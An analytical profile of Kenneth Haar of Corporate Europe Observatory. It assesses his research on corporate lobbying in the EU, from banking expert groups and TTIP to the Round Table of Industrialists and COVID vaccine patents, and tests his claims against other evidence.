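# Kenneth Haar: a career researching corporate lobbying in the European Union

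## Who Kenneth Haar is and how he works

Kenneth Haar is a researcher and campaigner who studies how companies lobby the European Union. Since 2008 he has worked for Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a small Brussels organisation that investigates corporate influence on EU policy and campaigns against it. His best-known work is on banks, trade and vaccine patents, and he brought much of it together in a book, *A Europe of Capital* (2024). His link to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, is mostly indirect, because he follows the technology lobby as one industry among several. His colleagues Camille Schyns and Bram Vranken have led CEO's main investigations of that law.

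Corporate Europe Observatory's *Who we are*, a staff page from late 2024, lists Haar's work areas as "Economic and social justice, democracy" and lists Big Tech under Vranken. Haar works from Copenhagen, according to the author note in his book, and the staff page gives a Danish phone number for him. He appears to have held the same job in 2025, when he told the University of Birmingham's People, Power, Politics Podcast that he had been "in this game for 17 years". He was then working mostly on how business groups contribute to the European Commission's plans for deregulation.

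No reliable published biography covers his working life before 2008. A 2022 note by Attac, a network of activists critical of economic globalisation, begins with him joining CEO. The Danish adult-education association DEO hosted two launches of the book's Danish edition in spring 2022. Its grant report, *Rapportskema for tilskud fra Pulje A og B samt Partipuljen* (2023), describes him only as a CEO analyst.

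### Corporate Europe Observatory

Olivier Hoedeman co-founded CEO in 1997, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, and in late 2024 he was still coordinating its research and campaigns. Haar writes that the team has never had more than 16 people. They split the work by subject (chemicals, farming, energy, technology), read the papers of obscure committees, attend conferences where they are not welcome, and publish reports for campaigns to use. They also lead walking tours of the Brussels European Quarter, stopping at lobbyists' front doors.

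Corporate Europe Observatory takes money from individual donors and foundations but refuses grants from corporations and EU institutions. It named fifteen foundations as funders for 2024, including Adessium (€149,000), the Open Society Initiative for Europe (€129,570) and the Sigrid Rausing Trust (£120,000), and put its total grants for 2023 at €980,178. Its policy allows funding from groups with political aims. Reset, which gave €70,167, says its goal is to stop large technology companies "from profiting off public harm". The Isvara Foundation, which gave €100,000, supports groups that oppose what it calls neo-liberal policies.

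CEO doesn't claim to be neutral either. Haar calls it a campaigning organisation "with a political project", which is to roll back the influence of big business over EU institutions. Its politics matter least for findings that readers can check against the Commission's own records, such as whether a commissioner met a bank on a certain day. They matter more in the choice of cases, since a group with this mission has little reason to look for files in which trade unions got the better access. They matter most when CEO goes from reporting that people met to claiming that their meeting is why the law came out as it did.

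### Who makes EU law, and who advises

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all proposals for EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council then amend and adopt them. Voters elect members of the Parliament (MEPs) directly, while the Council is made up of ministers from the national governments. Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal but cannot introduce one itself.

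Haar told the People, Power, Politics Podcast that lobbyists are normally in place well before any proposal reaches elected politicians, so anyone who starts watching when Parliament opens its debate has missed the stage at which the text took shape. His whole approach follows from this timing. He also says that lobbyists push to get into the Commission and that the Commission invites them in, above all through expert groups, which are bodies of outside advisers it sets up to help it prepare or apply laws. Haar's first project at CEO was about expert groups. Campaigners and the Commission have long disagreed about how many seats in these groups should go to the industry that a law will cover.

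### What the transparency register shows

The main public source on EU lobbying is the transparency register, a database of the organisations that lobby EU institutions and the spending and staff they declare. It held 17,269 organisations in April 2026, according to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), an article for the campaign group Transparency International EU. Companies and business associations made up 47% of them and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 27%.

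Researchers can combine the register with the Commission's published meetings to see who gets access. Kergueno found 27,523 logged meetings with the Commission since December 2024. 500 organisations accounted for 47% of them, and 84 of the 100 organisations with the most access represented corporate interests. NGOs took part in 16% of the meetings. This analysis has become much easier because, since December 2024, more than 1,400 Commission officials may meet only registered lobbyists and must publish the meetings with minutes.

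The register still has large gaps. MEPs can meet lobbyists who have not registered. Organisations can give a subsidiary's address as their home, so Google counts as Irish and the Chinese carmaker BYD as Dutch. The spending figures are whatever lobbyists choose to declare, and the Green MEP Daniel Freund (2026) points out that the law does not oblige anyone to register and that there are no effective sanctions. In *The EU's lobby league table* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) suspects a number of companies of declaring too little, but it also found that at least 12 of the 175 entries declaring €1 million or more looked implausibly high. Totals built on the register therefore need some caution, including the €381.75 million a year that CEO and its German partner LobbyControl (2026) reached by adding up the declared budgets of the 173 biggest corporate spenders.

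In a 2024 discussion with the left-wing MEP Özlem Demirel, *Corporate Capture and the EU's Democratic Deficit*, Haar said the register had gone from "a joke" to something flawed but useful. After Qatargate, the 2022 scandal over alleged payments from Qatar and Morocco for influence in the Parliament, MEPs promised to publish all their meetings with lobbyists. Haar told the People, Power, Politics Podcast that the idea "vanished quietly" within months, which seems too gloomy. Kergueno reports that publication became mandatory for all MEPs and their assistants, who have logged 63,518 meetings since June 2024. The data is hard to search, though, because only slightly over half of MEPs record lobbyists under their official register names.

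### How many lobbyists are there?

On the People, Power, Politics Podcast, Haar put the number of lobbyists in Brussels at 30,000 to 34,000 without giving a source. In his book, he gives a lower range of 25,000 to 30,000. EUfactcheck once tried to trace the common figure of 30,000. A politician's office had got it from LobbyControl, which had got it from Transparency International, which had worked it out from the register.

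Freund (2016) published that calculation in *How many lobbyists are there in Brussels?*, written for Transparency International before he became an MEP. The 9,860 organisations then on the register declared 91,251 people involved in lobbying. This total was absurdly high, largely because a few universities and others listed hundreds or thousands of staff. Freund excluded every organisation that declared more than 30 lobbyists, and assumed that the remaining exaggerations would balance out the lobbyists missing from the register. This left 37,351 people. He then kept only organisations with a current pass to the Parliament or a recent high-level meeting at the Commission, which left 26,483. His conservative estimate was 25,000 lobbyists in Brussels, plus 10,000 to 15,000 elsewhere in Europe who lobby there occasionally.

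So the usual figure is a reasonable guess that rests on a large assumption. It also counts people, many of whom lobby for only part of their working week. Freund's 26,483 lobbyists are equivalent to 11,222 full-time jobs. Only 6,240 people held a lobbyist's pass to the Parliament at the time.

The evidence for growth in the number of lobbyists is weaker than the evidence for the current number. Haar writes that the number has roughly doubled from an estimated 15,000 when he joined CEO in 2008. But CEO was already using the figure of 15,000 in 2003, so it can hardly be a measurement of 2008. The growth of the register is weak evidence too, since the 4,112 organisations that joined in 2025 did so largely because the new rules made registration a condition of access. There may well be far more lobbyists than in 2008, but these figures don't show how many more.

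Haar adds that the vast majority of lobbyists work, in one way or another, for big companies. The register's count of organisations doesn't show whether he is right, because a large trade association with dozens of lobbyists has one entry, just as a two-person charity does. His definition of a lobbyist is broad enough to include municipalities and environmental groups, and would also cover CEO's own campaigners.

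### Asking for the documents

A register entry gives a lobbyist's budget and fields of interest, but little about what the lobbyist asked an official to do. To find that out, Haar files access-to-documents requests. Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's equivalent of a freedom of information law, lets any citizen or resident ask an EU institution for documents it holds. The institution has 15 working days to answer and can extend the deadline. It may withhold material to protect, among other things, personal privacy, a company's commercial interests or a decision still being made. An applicant who is unhappy with the reply can file a "confirmatory application", which requires the institution to reconsider, and can then go to the European Ombudsman or the EU courts.

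Haar has filed many of his requests through AsktheEU, a website that publishes both the questions and the answers. He has made about 59 there since joining in 2011, according to the page *Kenneth Haar* (2026) by Access Info Europe, which runs the site. Their subjects follow his career closely. The oldest, from 2013 to 2016, concern rules for failing banks, meetings with the financial industry and the planned EU-US trade deal. In the spring of 2021 he asked mostly about vaccines, then about platform work and short-term rentals. By 2025 he was asking about the enforcement of single market rules and the "implementation dialogues" at which the Commission discusses existing laws with those they affect.

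One of the vaccine requests shows how he works. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed at the World Trade Organization that countries share COVID-19 vaccine technology. The Commission opposed the proposal, although its president had called six months earlier for a vaccine to be a common public good. To find out who had made that decision, Haar sent requests about industry, vaccines and patents to several parts of the Commission, including the president's office and the health department. The trade department registered his request as number 2021/0576 and sent him a numbered set of documents. On 6 April 2021 he thanked the officials and wrote back about a reference in document 11. AsktheEU labels the request "partially successful".

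Haar later said it took three months to find out that the decision lay with a trade policy committee of the Council, where civil servants from national ministries meet with the Commission. The exchange over document 11 suggests that a single reply rarely settles much. When one document mentions another, he asks again.

"Partially successful" is by far the most common result of Haar's requests. Of his 25 most recent requests on Access Info Europe's list, 18 have that label, four were successful, two were refused, and in one case the institution did not hold the information. Of the nine oldest, seven were partially successful and two successful. On AsktheEU the person who made the request normally picks the label, so it shows whether Haar got what he wanted, not whether the institution obeyed the law. "Partially successful" can mean that only some documents arrived, or that they arrived with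 names and passages blacked out. Persistence sometimes helps. In 2014 Haar marked as successful a request about a meeting between the Commission's then president, José Manuel Barroso, and the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of heads of large companies. The last reply in that case answers a confirmatory application, so he had needed the second stage to succeed.

An email Haar obtains can show that a company contacted an official, when it did so and what it asked for. Minutes show what one official thought worth writing down about a meeting. If a lobby group's wording later appears in a draft law, that is stronger evidence of influence, though the officials may have agreed with the group all along. Phone calls leave no record unless somebody takes a note. What Haar finds also depends on how he words his requests. He has asked for exchanges with EFPIA, the European drug makers'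 federation, and such a request will return letters from drug makers and none from patients' groups. His statement that industry was practically the only partner for dialogue in the vaccine case may be right, but checking it requires a search for everyone else's letters as well.

A long record of meetings also does not show that the lobbyists won. In *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen compared outcomes across a large number of legislative proposals and found business no more influential than other interests. Their finding is consistent with everything Haar has documented about access, because a company can have many meetings and still lose.

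Sometimes the documents Haar receives do not contain the information he requested. In February 2016 he wrote to the Commission's central secretariat about a request on regulatory cooperation with the United States, saying that he had received documents but could not confirm that they contained what he had asked for.

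## Banks, expert groups and trade, 2008 to 2016

Haar arrived at CEO as the financial crisis broke, and in much of his early work there he examined who had advised the Commission on the rules that had just failed. His essay *Stop listening to banks*, from about 2012, begins in the late 1990s, when European governments agreed to build a single market for financial services. Haar writes that they wanted to remove barriers for banks, not to contain the risks that banks took. Whenever the Commission drafted or reviewed a law, it called in the big institutions and wrote a proposal in line with their advice. Governments and MEPs then adopted the proposal with minor changes, and hardly anyone outside the industry was paying attention. In his 2024 discussion with Demirel, Haar said that bankers advised on banks and fund managers advised on hedge funds, and that sometimes the advice was to pass no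 law at all.

Charlie McCreevy, who had run the EU's financial market policy as commissioner for about five years, conceded part of this in February 2009. He warned against becoming "captive" to the lobbyists with the biggest budgets. He said many of the same people had talked legislators into clauses that contributed to the lax standards behind the crisis, but he did not identify the clauses.

### Hedge funds

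Hedge funds are investment funds for wealthy and institutional investors, and they often trade with a lot of borrowed money. They are Haar's best example because the advice on them really was to do nothing.

In early 2006 the Commission asked a group of 16 practitioners what Europe should do about the industry. The group's members came from firms such as Deutsche Bank, Allianz and Barclays Global Investors, according to *Industry to call for €50,000 minimum EU hedge fund threshold*, a news article from that summer. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On EU Investment Fund Industry* (2006), which the financial news site Mondo Visione republished, the Commission said it had picked people with direct commercial experience from names that trade associations put forward. Investors' groups, regulators and the European Central Bank could attend only as observers.

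The group advised against any specific EU legislation, although some members would have accepted light regulation of fund managers. The Commission admitted that the report gave only the industry's view, and it invited everyone else to a public hearing. But it also said the case against regulating the funds' products and investment policies was convincing. Agence Europe's *Commission favours limited changes to investment rules* (2006) reported that McCreevy told the hearing he preferred a low-key approach, while the Socialist group in the Parliament called the industry reports biased. This evidence strongly supports Haar's account of the events of 2006.

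Haar's claim that there were "no European rules at all on hedge funds before 2010/2011" is slightly overstated. In its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the European Commission described the existing regime as a mixture of national law, general EU provisions and industry standards. In *Lobbying under Pressure* (2013), the political scientist Cornelia Woll points out that British managers needed accreditation from the national regulator and that Germany banned the funds' investment techniques until 2004. A 2004 EU investor protection law also touched on some of the funds' activities. But the EU had no law written for hedge funds before the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/61/EU* (2011), which gave governments until July 2013 to put it into national law.

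The example also does not show that a lack of EU rules caused the crisis. In 2009 the Commission thought that these funds had not caused it, but that hedge funds had helped to inflate asset prices and had made the falls worse by selling quickly.

The 2011 directive is hard to explain as simple capture, because the industry had wanted no law at all. Woll interviewed about a dozen officials and lobbyists and concluded that the crisis had made hedge funds a public issue, and that once voters cared, governments chose which lobbyists to listen to. France could have defended its own investment industry, but President Nicolas Sarkozy sided with Germany because strict regulation suited his electoral strategy. Lobbying continued, but it had to fit what governments already wanted. *Influence, affluence and media salience*, a study of 41 EU policy issues, similarly found that money helps lobbyists,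 but less so when an issue is prominent in the news.

The industry still had much influence over the details. Staff of the Parliament's Green group estimated that financial lobbyists had written 900 of the 1,700 amendments that MEPs tabled to the directive, though this doesn't show how many were adopted. Haar's argument seems strongest for the years before 2008, when few people were watching, and weaker for the laws that followed.

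### Counting the advisers

Haar helped write *Would you bank on them?* (2009), Corporate Europe Observatory's first report on the financial crisis. SpinWatch, one of the four groups that published it, names him as an author in its press release, *EU banks on insiders to fix the financial crisis* (2009). *Would you bank on them?* examined the careers of the de Larosière group, the eight men whom the EU had asked in 2008 how to reform financial supervision. Four had close ties to large financial companies: Jacques de Larosière to BNP Paribas, Rainer Masera to Lehman Brothers, Otmar Issing to Goldman Sachs and Onno Ruding to Citigroup. A fifth had headed the British regulator that failed to see the crisis coming.

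These ties are easy to verify, but at least one of the de Larosière group's conclusions would have been hard to predict from them. The group called for closer regulation of hedge funds, though it was less strict with banks, and the Commission cited the group when it proposed the directive.

A larger study, *A captive Commission* by Haar, Pohl and colleagues (2009), followed that October. It came out under the name of ALTER-EU, a coalition of more than 160 organisations that campaigns for lobbying rules, with Haar as the first of four named authors. They collected the membership lists of the 19 expert groups that advised the Commission's internal market department on finance, and sorted the members by employer. They found 229 people from industry, more than the roughly 150 officials who made financial policy in the department. Of the non-governmental members whose affiliation was public, 84%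 came from industry, 8% from trade unions, and 4% each from consumer groups and academia.

The 84% figure excludes 246 members from governments and other public bodies. Industry had about 43% of all 538 outside experts, and seven of the 19 groups consisted of member states' representatives. This doesn't answer the criticism of the Commission, because industry's share was far larger in the earlier groups behind its financial market strategy. In the eight whose membership was known, 160 of 167 experts came from the financial industry.

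Haar and colleagues used case studies to connect the membership of expert groups with policy outcomes. One concerns Basel II, an international agreement that let banks assess the risk of their own investments when calculating how much capital to hold. The Commission put it into EU law after consulting, among others, a banking group in which 21 of the 23 members came from the industry. That group saw no reason to question the agreement. A separate panel representing users of financial services objected to relying on a "closed shop" of suppliers and technical experts, apparently without effect.

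The case of credit rating agencies fits their argument less well, because counting industry seats on the advisory groups would not have predicted the result in either 2005 or 2008. The agencies, which are private firms, had given top marks to securities built on bad American mortgages. The group that advised against regulating them in 2005 consisted of national financial authorities, not bankers. Haar and colleagues stress that it had consulted the industry at length, which is fair, but many regulators at the time may simply have believed in light rules. In 2008 a group made up entirely of people from financial companies warned that full regulation could be counter-productive. The Commission proposed a regulation anyway, though Haar and colleagues thought it far too weak.

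### The size of the financial lobby

By 2014 CEO was working with two Austrian labour organisations to measure the whole financial lobby. *The Fire Power of the Financial Lobby* (Wolf, Haar and Hoedeman, 2014) estimated that the lobby comprised more than 700 organisations, employed about 1,700 lobbyists and spent €123 million a year. Trade unions, consumer groups and NGOs together spent less than €4 million on the same subject, so the financial lobby outspent them by at least 30 to one.

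Because registration was voluntary, Wolf and colleagues could not simply add up the figures in the transparency register. They first identified every organisation with a record of involvement in financial policy, using 17 Commission consultations, three parliamentary ones, the membership of advisory groups, and lists of lobby contacts that some MEPs published. For registered companies, they accepted the declared spending, took the midpoint where the register gave a range, and removed obvious errors. This gave a total of €97 million and 1,250 lobbyists. The other €26 million and 450 lobbyists are an estimate for organisations outside the register. The researchers generally assumed that each of these had at least one person working on EU rules, and estimated the cost from a recruitment firm's salary figures.

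They call the total conservative, and in some respects it is, since the estimate for unregistered firms leaves out travel, events and taxes on salaries. But they could also have counted a lobbyist for an unregistered bank that answered one consultation and may not have had one. The comparison with civil society has a smaller flaw, because for unregistered groups they assumed a salary of €36,000 for a campaigner and €70,000 to €100,000 for an industry lobbyist. Still, no plausible correction would close a gap of 30 to one.

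Other headline figures need more careful reading. According to the summary, the industry outnumbered civil society organisations by more than seven to one, but that ratio refers to contacts with the institutions. The report's counts, about 700 against 150, give a ratio of roughly five to one. The financial lobby "dominated" 15 of 17 expert groups only in the sense that it had more members than NGOs, consumer groups and unions combined. By the report's percentages, it had an outright majority in 12.

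When the survey came out, Haar said these numbers were "an important part of the explanation" for why reform had proved difficult. The numbers alone can't establish that, because a wave of new financial laws would have drawn lobbyists to Brussels whether or not they succeeded. Fox (2014), in *Financial sector spends €120mn on EU lobbying*, noted that lobbying had boomed as the EU's law-making powers grew.

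### Bankers and bakers

According to Haar, the Commission answered this criticism by saying, "if you want advice on banks, you don't ask a baker." Banking rules depend on details that few outsiders know, and a law that gets them wrong can do real damage. Few outsiders have the time to learn them, either. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that very few of the 150 civil society organisations in their survey had anyone working full-time on EU financial policy.

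The Commission's own guidelines asked for a diversity of viewpoints, to stop vested interests from distorting the advice it received, and described pluralism as the final test of that advice's quality. Knowing how a bank measures its risks doesn't settle how much of that risk taxpayers should bear. *Commission's advisers on financial markets*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that the Green MEP Sven Giegold conceded that experts without financial links to the industry might be hard to find, but said that the Commission did not even try. He pointed to academics who had predicted the crisis and to NGOs with detailed proposals.

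The pressure had some effect. McCreevy's successor, Michel Barnier, promised in November 2010 to end the financial sector's domination of the groups, as EUobserver's *Barnier to end domination of bank lobby in EU advisory groups* (2010) reported. By May 2011 industry's share of the non-governmental seats had fallen from 84% to 73% (202 of 276). The department's own figures that December showed a still lower share, though Corporate Europe Observatory's *DG Internal Market's expert groups* (2011) found an alliance of companies and business schools among the members listed as academics.

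Parliament had more leverage because it could freeze the groups' budgets. It did so, and released the money after the Commission promised reform. ALTER-EU's *New research reveals Commission still puts big business in charge* (2013) examined every group created in the following year and concluded that business still dominated key ones.

The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, opened her own inquiry in 2014. She asked the Commission for binding rules that would define balanced membership for different kinds of group. In May 2016 the Commission adopted new rules that generally require public calls for applications, and lobbying organisations must be on the transparency register before they can join. However, the rules only require departments to aim for balanced membership as far as possible.

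Haar says campaigners won the wording about balance "through very hard work over the years", but he also says, without giving figures, that the Commission finds balance practical only "on rare occasions". The fall from 84% to 73% suggests that a commissioner who cared about balance could change the membership fairly quickly, though the loose wording doesn't require commissioners to do so.

### Following one law

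Through his requests about the bank recovery and resolution directive, Haar tried to follow a single law from the inside. The directive was among the most important laws of the period for banks. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014) sets out how authorities should deal with a failing bank, so that shareholders and creditors take losses before taxpayers do.

The industry was involved well before the Commission published its 2012 proposal. Transparency International's *Licence to kill* (2011) is an eyewitness account of a February 2011 meeting where the Commission's banking experts discussed its plans for handling bank failures. The writer counted one independent academic, one national consumer organisation and two NGOs or think tanks among the about 40 full members present. Haar notes in his essay that 23 of the group's 42 members belonged to a single lobby organisation,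 the Institute of International Finance.

He then asked the Council, where governments were negotiating the text, about the proposed directive. It answered in June 2013, and he marked the request as successful. He also asked about the Commission's communication with the European Banking Federation while the Commission was preparing the directive. Wolf and colleagues found the federation to be the most active financial lobby in Brussels, with 15 consultation responses and declared spending of about €4.4 million a year. The Commission's reply is dated 6 May 2014, nine days before the directive became law, and Haar marked that request as only partially successful.

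The documents on how the law began reached Haar nine days before the law was finished. That was too late for anyone to use them to change it, though they could still help to explain it.

### The trade deal with the United States

The EU and the United States began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) in 2013. CEO objected to plans that would let foreign investors sue governments before arbitration panels instead of ordinary courts. It also opposed "regulatory cooperation", under which each side would consult the other about planned rules. CEO feared this would give companies on both sides of the Atlantic a chance to stop rules they disliked before any parliament had seen them. Haar's own requests focused on this part of the deal. In 2015 he asked for a list of "early warning items" in EU-US regulatory cooperation, and in 2016 for documents on the Commission's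 TTIP meetings with outside interests.

Negotiators held their last round in October 2016. The talks stopped after Donald Trump won the US presidency the next month, and in 2019 the Council declared its negotiating mandate obsolete. Haar describes himself as "a small cog in the wheel" of the campaign and credits the result to "huge popular mobilisation in many European countries". He admits that such victories tend to be defensive.

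More than three million people signed a petition against TTIP and its Canadian counterpart, and the protests made TTIP harder to defend in Germany, Austria and France. The negotiators also disagreed about farm products, European access to American public contracts, and whether the deal should cover financial regulation. In August 2016 Germany's economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said that 14 rounds of talks had not produced agreement on a single one of 27 chapters. The EU's similar deal with Canada survived many of the same protests, which suggests that public opposition alone was not enough to stop TTIP. Haar's claim that "we defeated" TTIP is probably too strong, though the campaign helped to ensure that there was no quick deal to sign before Trump took office.

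### Barroso and Goldman Sachs

José Manuel Barroso was president of the Commission during the financial crisis and the start of the TTIP talks. In July 2016 Goldman Sachs announced that he would chair its international arm and advise the bank. Haar told the People, Power, Politics Podcast that the move "should never have been approved". He acknowledges the Commission's cooling-off period for former members, but thinks some moves from the Commission to lobby groups should be stopped altogether.

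His account of the rules is slightly inaccurate. He says Barroso had been out of office for two years, but it had been 20 months. The cooling-off period was then 18 months, so Barroso did not need the Commission's approval and never got it. Barroso still had a treaty duty to act with "integrity and discretion" in accepting jobs after leaving office. An ethics committee concluded in October 2016 that he had not broken this duty, although it criticised his judgement.

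In 2018 the Commission lengthened the period to two years for commissioners and three for presidents, a rule under which Barroso would have needed permission. Haar's objection would still apply, because a longer wait does not stop a former president from using his contacts once it ends. Barroso had promised not to lobby for the bank. In October 2017 he met a serving vice-president of the Commission, Jyrki Katainen, who publicly recorded it as a meeting with Goldman Sachs. In March 2018 O'Reilly found that the Commission had committed maladministration by never taking a formal decision on Barroso's job.

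## The book "A Europe of Capital" and its argument

Until 2022 Haar mostly wrote about one law, one committee or one industry at a time. In his book he tries to draw broader conclusions from that work. DEO published it in Danish in April 2022 as *Kapitalens Europa*. The Brussels office of the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is affiliated with the German left-wing party Die Linke, published a revised English edition in 2024. A German edition followed in 2025, along with Haar's online supplement, *A Europe of Capital Post-script 2025*. The German foreign ministry funded the English edition, although Haar suggests in it that governments should sometimes disobey EU rules.

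Haar argues that business groups have won fights over individual laws and also helped design the EU's institutions, its lawmaking procedures and parts of its treaties. This claim is much more ambitious than any in the finance reports, and much harder to prove.

### What a competition state is

Haar takes the idea of a "competition state" from an academic debate that began in the 1980s and relies mainly on the British theorist Bob Jessop. Jessop starts from the welfare states that western European countries built after 1945. Those states aimed for full employment, kept up demand through wage agreements and social benefits, managed the economy nationally and stepped in when markets failed. A competition state mainly tries to give companies based on its territory the best conditions for beating foreign rivals, including when they operate abroad. It may still pursue jobs and social rights, but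 mainly as a result of competitiveness.

Haar calls the EU an unfinished competition state because taxes and social policy are still mostly national. He admits that scholars who write about competition states rarely apply the term to the EU, and tend to play down its role when they do. He answers the objection that the EU has no monopoly on force by arguing that modern states do many other things, such as regulating markets and promoting technology, and that the EU does a lot of these.

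"Competitiveness" is the weak point in this theory. A former senior official of the European Round Table of Industrialists told the political scientist Bastiaan van Apeldoorn that the word was "like a paper bag into which you put things". Haar told the People, Power, Politics Podcast that the Commission's website doesn't clearly define it either, and that in practice it means whatever corporate lobby groups ask for. This is a reasonable complaint about the Commission, but it also weakens Haar's argument, since it's hard to show that one aim dominates EU policy when that aim can mean almost anything. He writes that social and environmental aims are "always subordinated" to competitiveness. Near the end of the book he also writes that big business doesn't dictate everything the EU does, and cites data protection law as a case where the EU did well. He doesn't explain how many such cases would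 prove him wrong.

The Commission is also less united on this than the theory implies. Its own research service, the Joint Research Centre, warned in *Future-proofing the European model* that a one-sided focus on competitiveness "risks undermining the overall European project".

### The Round Table's demands

The Round Table is central to Haar's account. Pehr Gyllenhammar, the head of Volvo, founded it in 1983 with help from Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry. It now brings together the leaders of around 60 large companies. About once a year they meet the French president, the German chancellor and the president of the Commission to discuss where the EU should go.

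Haar concentrates on December 1993, just after the Maastricht treaty created the European Union. That month the Round Table published *Beating the Crisis*, a list of demands, and the Commission published a long plan for growth, competitiveness and employment. Haar compares the two texts with each other and with what the EU later did.

| Demand in 1993 | What followed, on Haar's evidence | How well it fits |
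|---|---|---|
| Put competitiveness at the top of the European agenda | In 2000, EU leaders set the goal of becoming the world's most competitive knowledge economy | Closely |
| Create a competitiveness council with business members | In 1995 the Commission set up a group of 13, including people from Unilever, ABB, BP and Nokia | Partly, since the group only gave advice |
| Let competition policy allow strong European companies to emerge | The Commission approves almost all mergers | Closely |
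| Make labour markets more flexible | After the euro crisis, the EU pressed governments to change their labour laws | Partly, since national governments still pass these laws |
| Halt new regulation for a time | The "Better Regulation" programme began in 2002, but single market laws in force rose from 1,796 that year to 6,436 in 2020 | Poorly |

In his 2024 discussion with Demirel, Haar said that the Round Table got its way on "practically" all points. That claim is too strong. On regulation, he answers that most single market laws open up markets by replacing national rules, and that companies like such laws. That may well be true, but if both fewer laws and more laws count as a victory for business, the number of laws isn't evidence of who won.

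The liberalisation of financial markets was an important change, but it was not among the Round Table's top priorities in 1993. Haar writes that the pressure for it came from the British government and the financial industry. The 1993 demands were also so broad that some were likely to be met whoever was lobbying. A better test would also count how many of the demands made by trade unions and environmental groups at the time were met.

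### Influence or agreement?

Even a perfect match would not show that the Round Table caused what followed, because governments may have wanted the same things already, but Haar has some good evidence of influence. In January 1985 Wisse Dekker, the head of Philips, published a five-year plan for removing trade barriers in Europe. Three days later the new Commission president, Jacques Delors, gave a speech that drew heavily on it, and within months the Commission had turned much the same programme into an official paper. In 1993 Delors called the Round Table one of the main forces behind the single market. A senior Round Table figure told van Apeldoorn that the two sides had seen each other's drafts that year.

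Keith Richardson, the Round Table's former secretary general, made an even bolder claim. In 1995 the Round Table wrote to EU leaders urging them to keep to the timetable for the single currency, and Richardson later said, "we asked them to do that. And they did it." Richardson, who wrote a memoir of the group's work, *Big Business and the European Agenda* (2000), had an obvious reason to give the group credit. The letter also asked the leaders to do something they had already committed to in the Maastricht treaty.

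There is also a lot of evidence for agreement. The 1957 Treaty of Rome set free movement of goods, people, services and capital as a goal 26 years before the Round Table existed. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher were cutting back the state with little or no involvement from the Round Table. The historian Laurent Warlouzet, in *The European Union as a Driver of 'High Neoliberalism' (1992–2015)* (2026), treats the single market and the single currency as part of a period in which such policies spread worldwide. The Round Table changed along with everyone else. Haar notes that it began with fairly protectionist views on trade and had dropped them a decade later, and that its German members were at first reluctant about the single currency.

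*Political Economy of State-Business Relations in Europe* starts from the transfer of powers to the EU and examines how business associations adapted to it. In this account, the lobby developed in response to the institutions, whereas Haar argues that it helped build them. Both could be true, since the Commission helped create the Round Table and then took its advice.

Haar accepts much of this. He writes that business leaders gained positions of influence because their long-term goals matched those of the political elite, and he calls the relationship "a kind of symbiosis". There is good evidence that the Round Table affected the timing and wording of EU plans, and probably which plans came first, but much weaker evidence that the EU would have taken a different direction without it.

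### The vaccine patents

Haar's best-documented example of a big decision made out of public view is the EU's refusal to suspend patents on COVID-19 vaccines. On 24 April 2020 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told an online meeting of the World Health Organization that a vaccine would be "our common universal good", available everywhere at affordable prices. Cheap or donated doses would have fulfilled this promise, so it was not clearly about patents. But two months later, the Commission and the Council agreed that the Commission would talk to drug companies about sharing intellectual property. According to Haar, the purchase contracts the Commission then signed contained no clauses on sharing technology.

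In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed suspending world trade rules on patents, trade secrets and industrial designs for COVID-19 vaccines, medicines and tests. The EU opposed the proposal from the start. Haar's access-to-documents requests did not show who had decided this. He and his colleagues got a clear picture only when they obtained confidential papers from the German parliament, which showed that the Council's trade policy committee had discussed the proposal on 8 January 2021. No government's representative opposed the Commission's position, though officials from six countries, including Germany and France, were concerned about how to persuade the public to accept it. In June 2021, Haar, Olivier Hoedeman and Hans van Scharen wrote about the EU's role in an article carried by the website Brave New Europe.

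Ministers took up the subject only after the United States said in May 2021 that it would support a waiver for vaccines. They discussed it on 20 May, though it wasn't on the meeting's public agenda. Haar reports that only France, Hungary and Spain wanted a temporary waiver. Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands had sounded sympathetic in public but sided with the majority against it.

This is strong evidence of a democratic deficit, the gap between the power of EU bodies and voters' control over them. But it doesn't fit very well with Haar's emphasis on the Commission. National officials supported the policy, and then national ministers did too, though some had told their own voters something else. The essay *Unaccountable Europe*, in the magazine Eurozine, blames the democratic deficit on member states and their secrecy, and explicitly not on "Brussels bureaucrats". The vaccine case supports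 that view at least as well as it supports Haar's.

To examine whether the drug industry was behind the decision, CEO counted the meetings about COVID-19 vaccines and medicines that commissioners and their closest officials held between March 2020 and March 2021. They met individual drug companies 44 times and the industry's associations 117 times, but met an organisation that disagreed with the industry about patents only once. The Commission was buying vaccines that year, so many of these meetings would have happened whatever it thought about patents. The count also leaves out meetings with the national officials on the trade committee. It is harder to excuse the Commission's refusal to meet a senior manager from Doctors Without Borders.

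The first of two arguments Haar reports against the waiver was that companies won't invest in new medicines unless governments protect their patents. He calls this hollow because taxpayers had paid so much of the cost. The German government gave BioNTech more than €400 million, about half of what he says it cost to develop the vaccine with Pfizer. That's a good argument for sharing this vaccine, but it doesn't show what companies would do in the next pandemic if they expected governments to suspend their patents again.

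The second argument was that practical supply problems were holding back production, and that new manufacturers wouldn't solve them. Haar's evidence against this is mixed. A document the Commission released to CEO lists shortages of filters, disposable bags and test tubes. He dismisses these as mundane items that many companies could find for themselves, but a factory can't make vaccines without them. In Haar's favour, Nicole Lurie of CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, said in February 2021 that production capacity was going unused and that vaccine companies were very reluctant to form partnerships.

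The case of Afrigen, a South African laboratory, suggests that both sides were partly right. Its researchers copied Moderna's vaccine after the company said it would not enforce its patents in a number of poorer countries. So Africa had the skills, contrary to what some politicians had said. But Moderna did little to help, and Haar writes that this made progress very slow. A waiver lets others copy a product but does not require its owner to teach them how, so it might have produced few extra doses in 2021. Haar acknowledges that nobody has carefully studied what relaxing the rules would have achieved.

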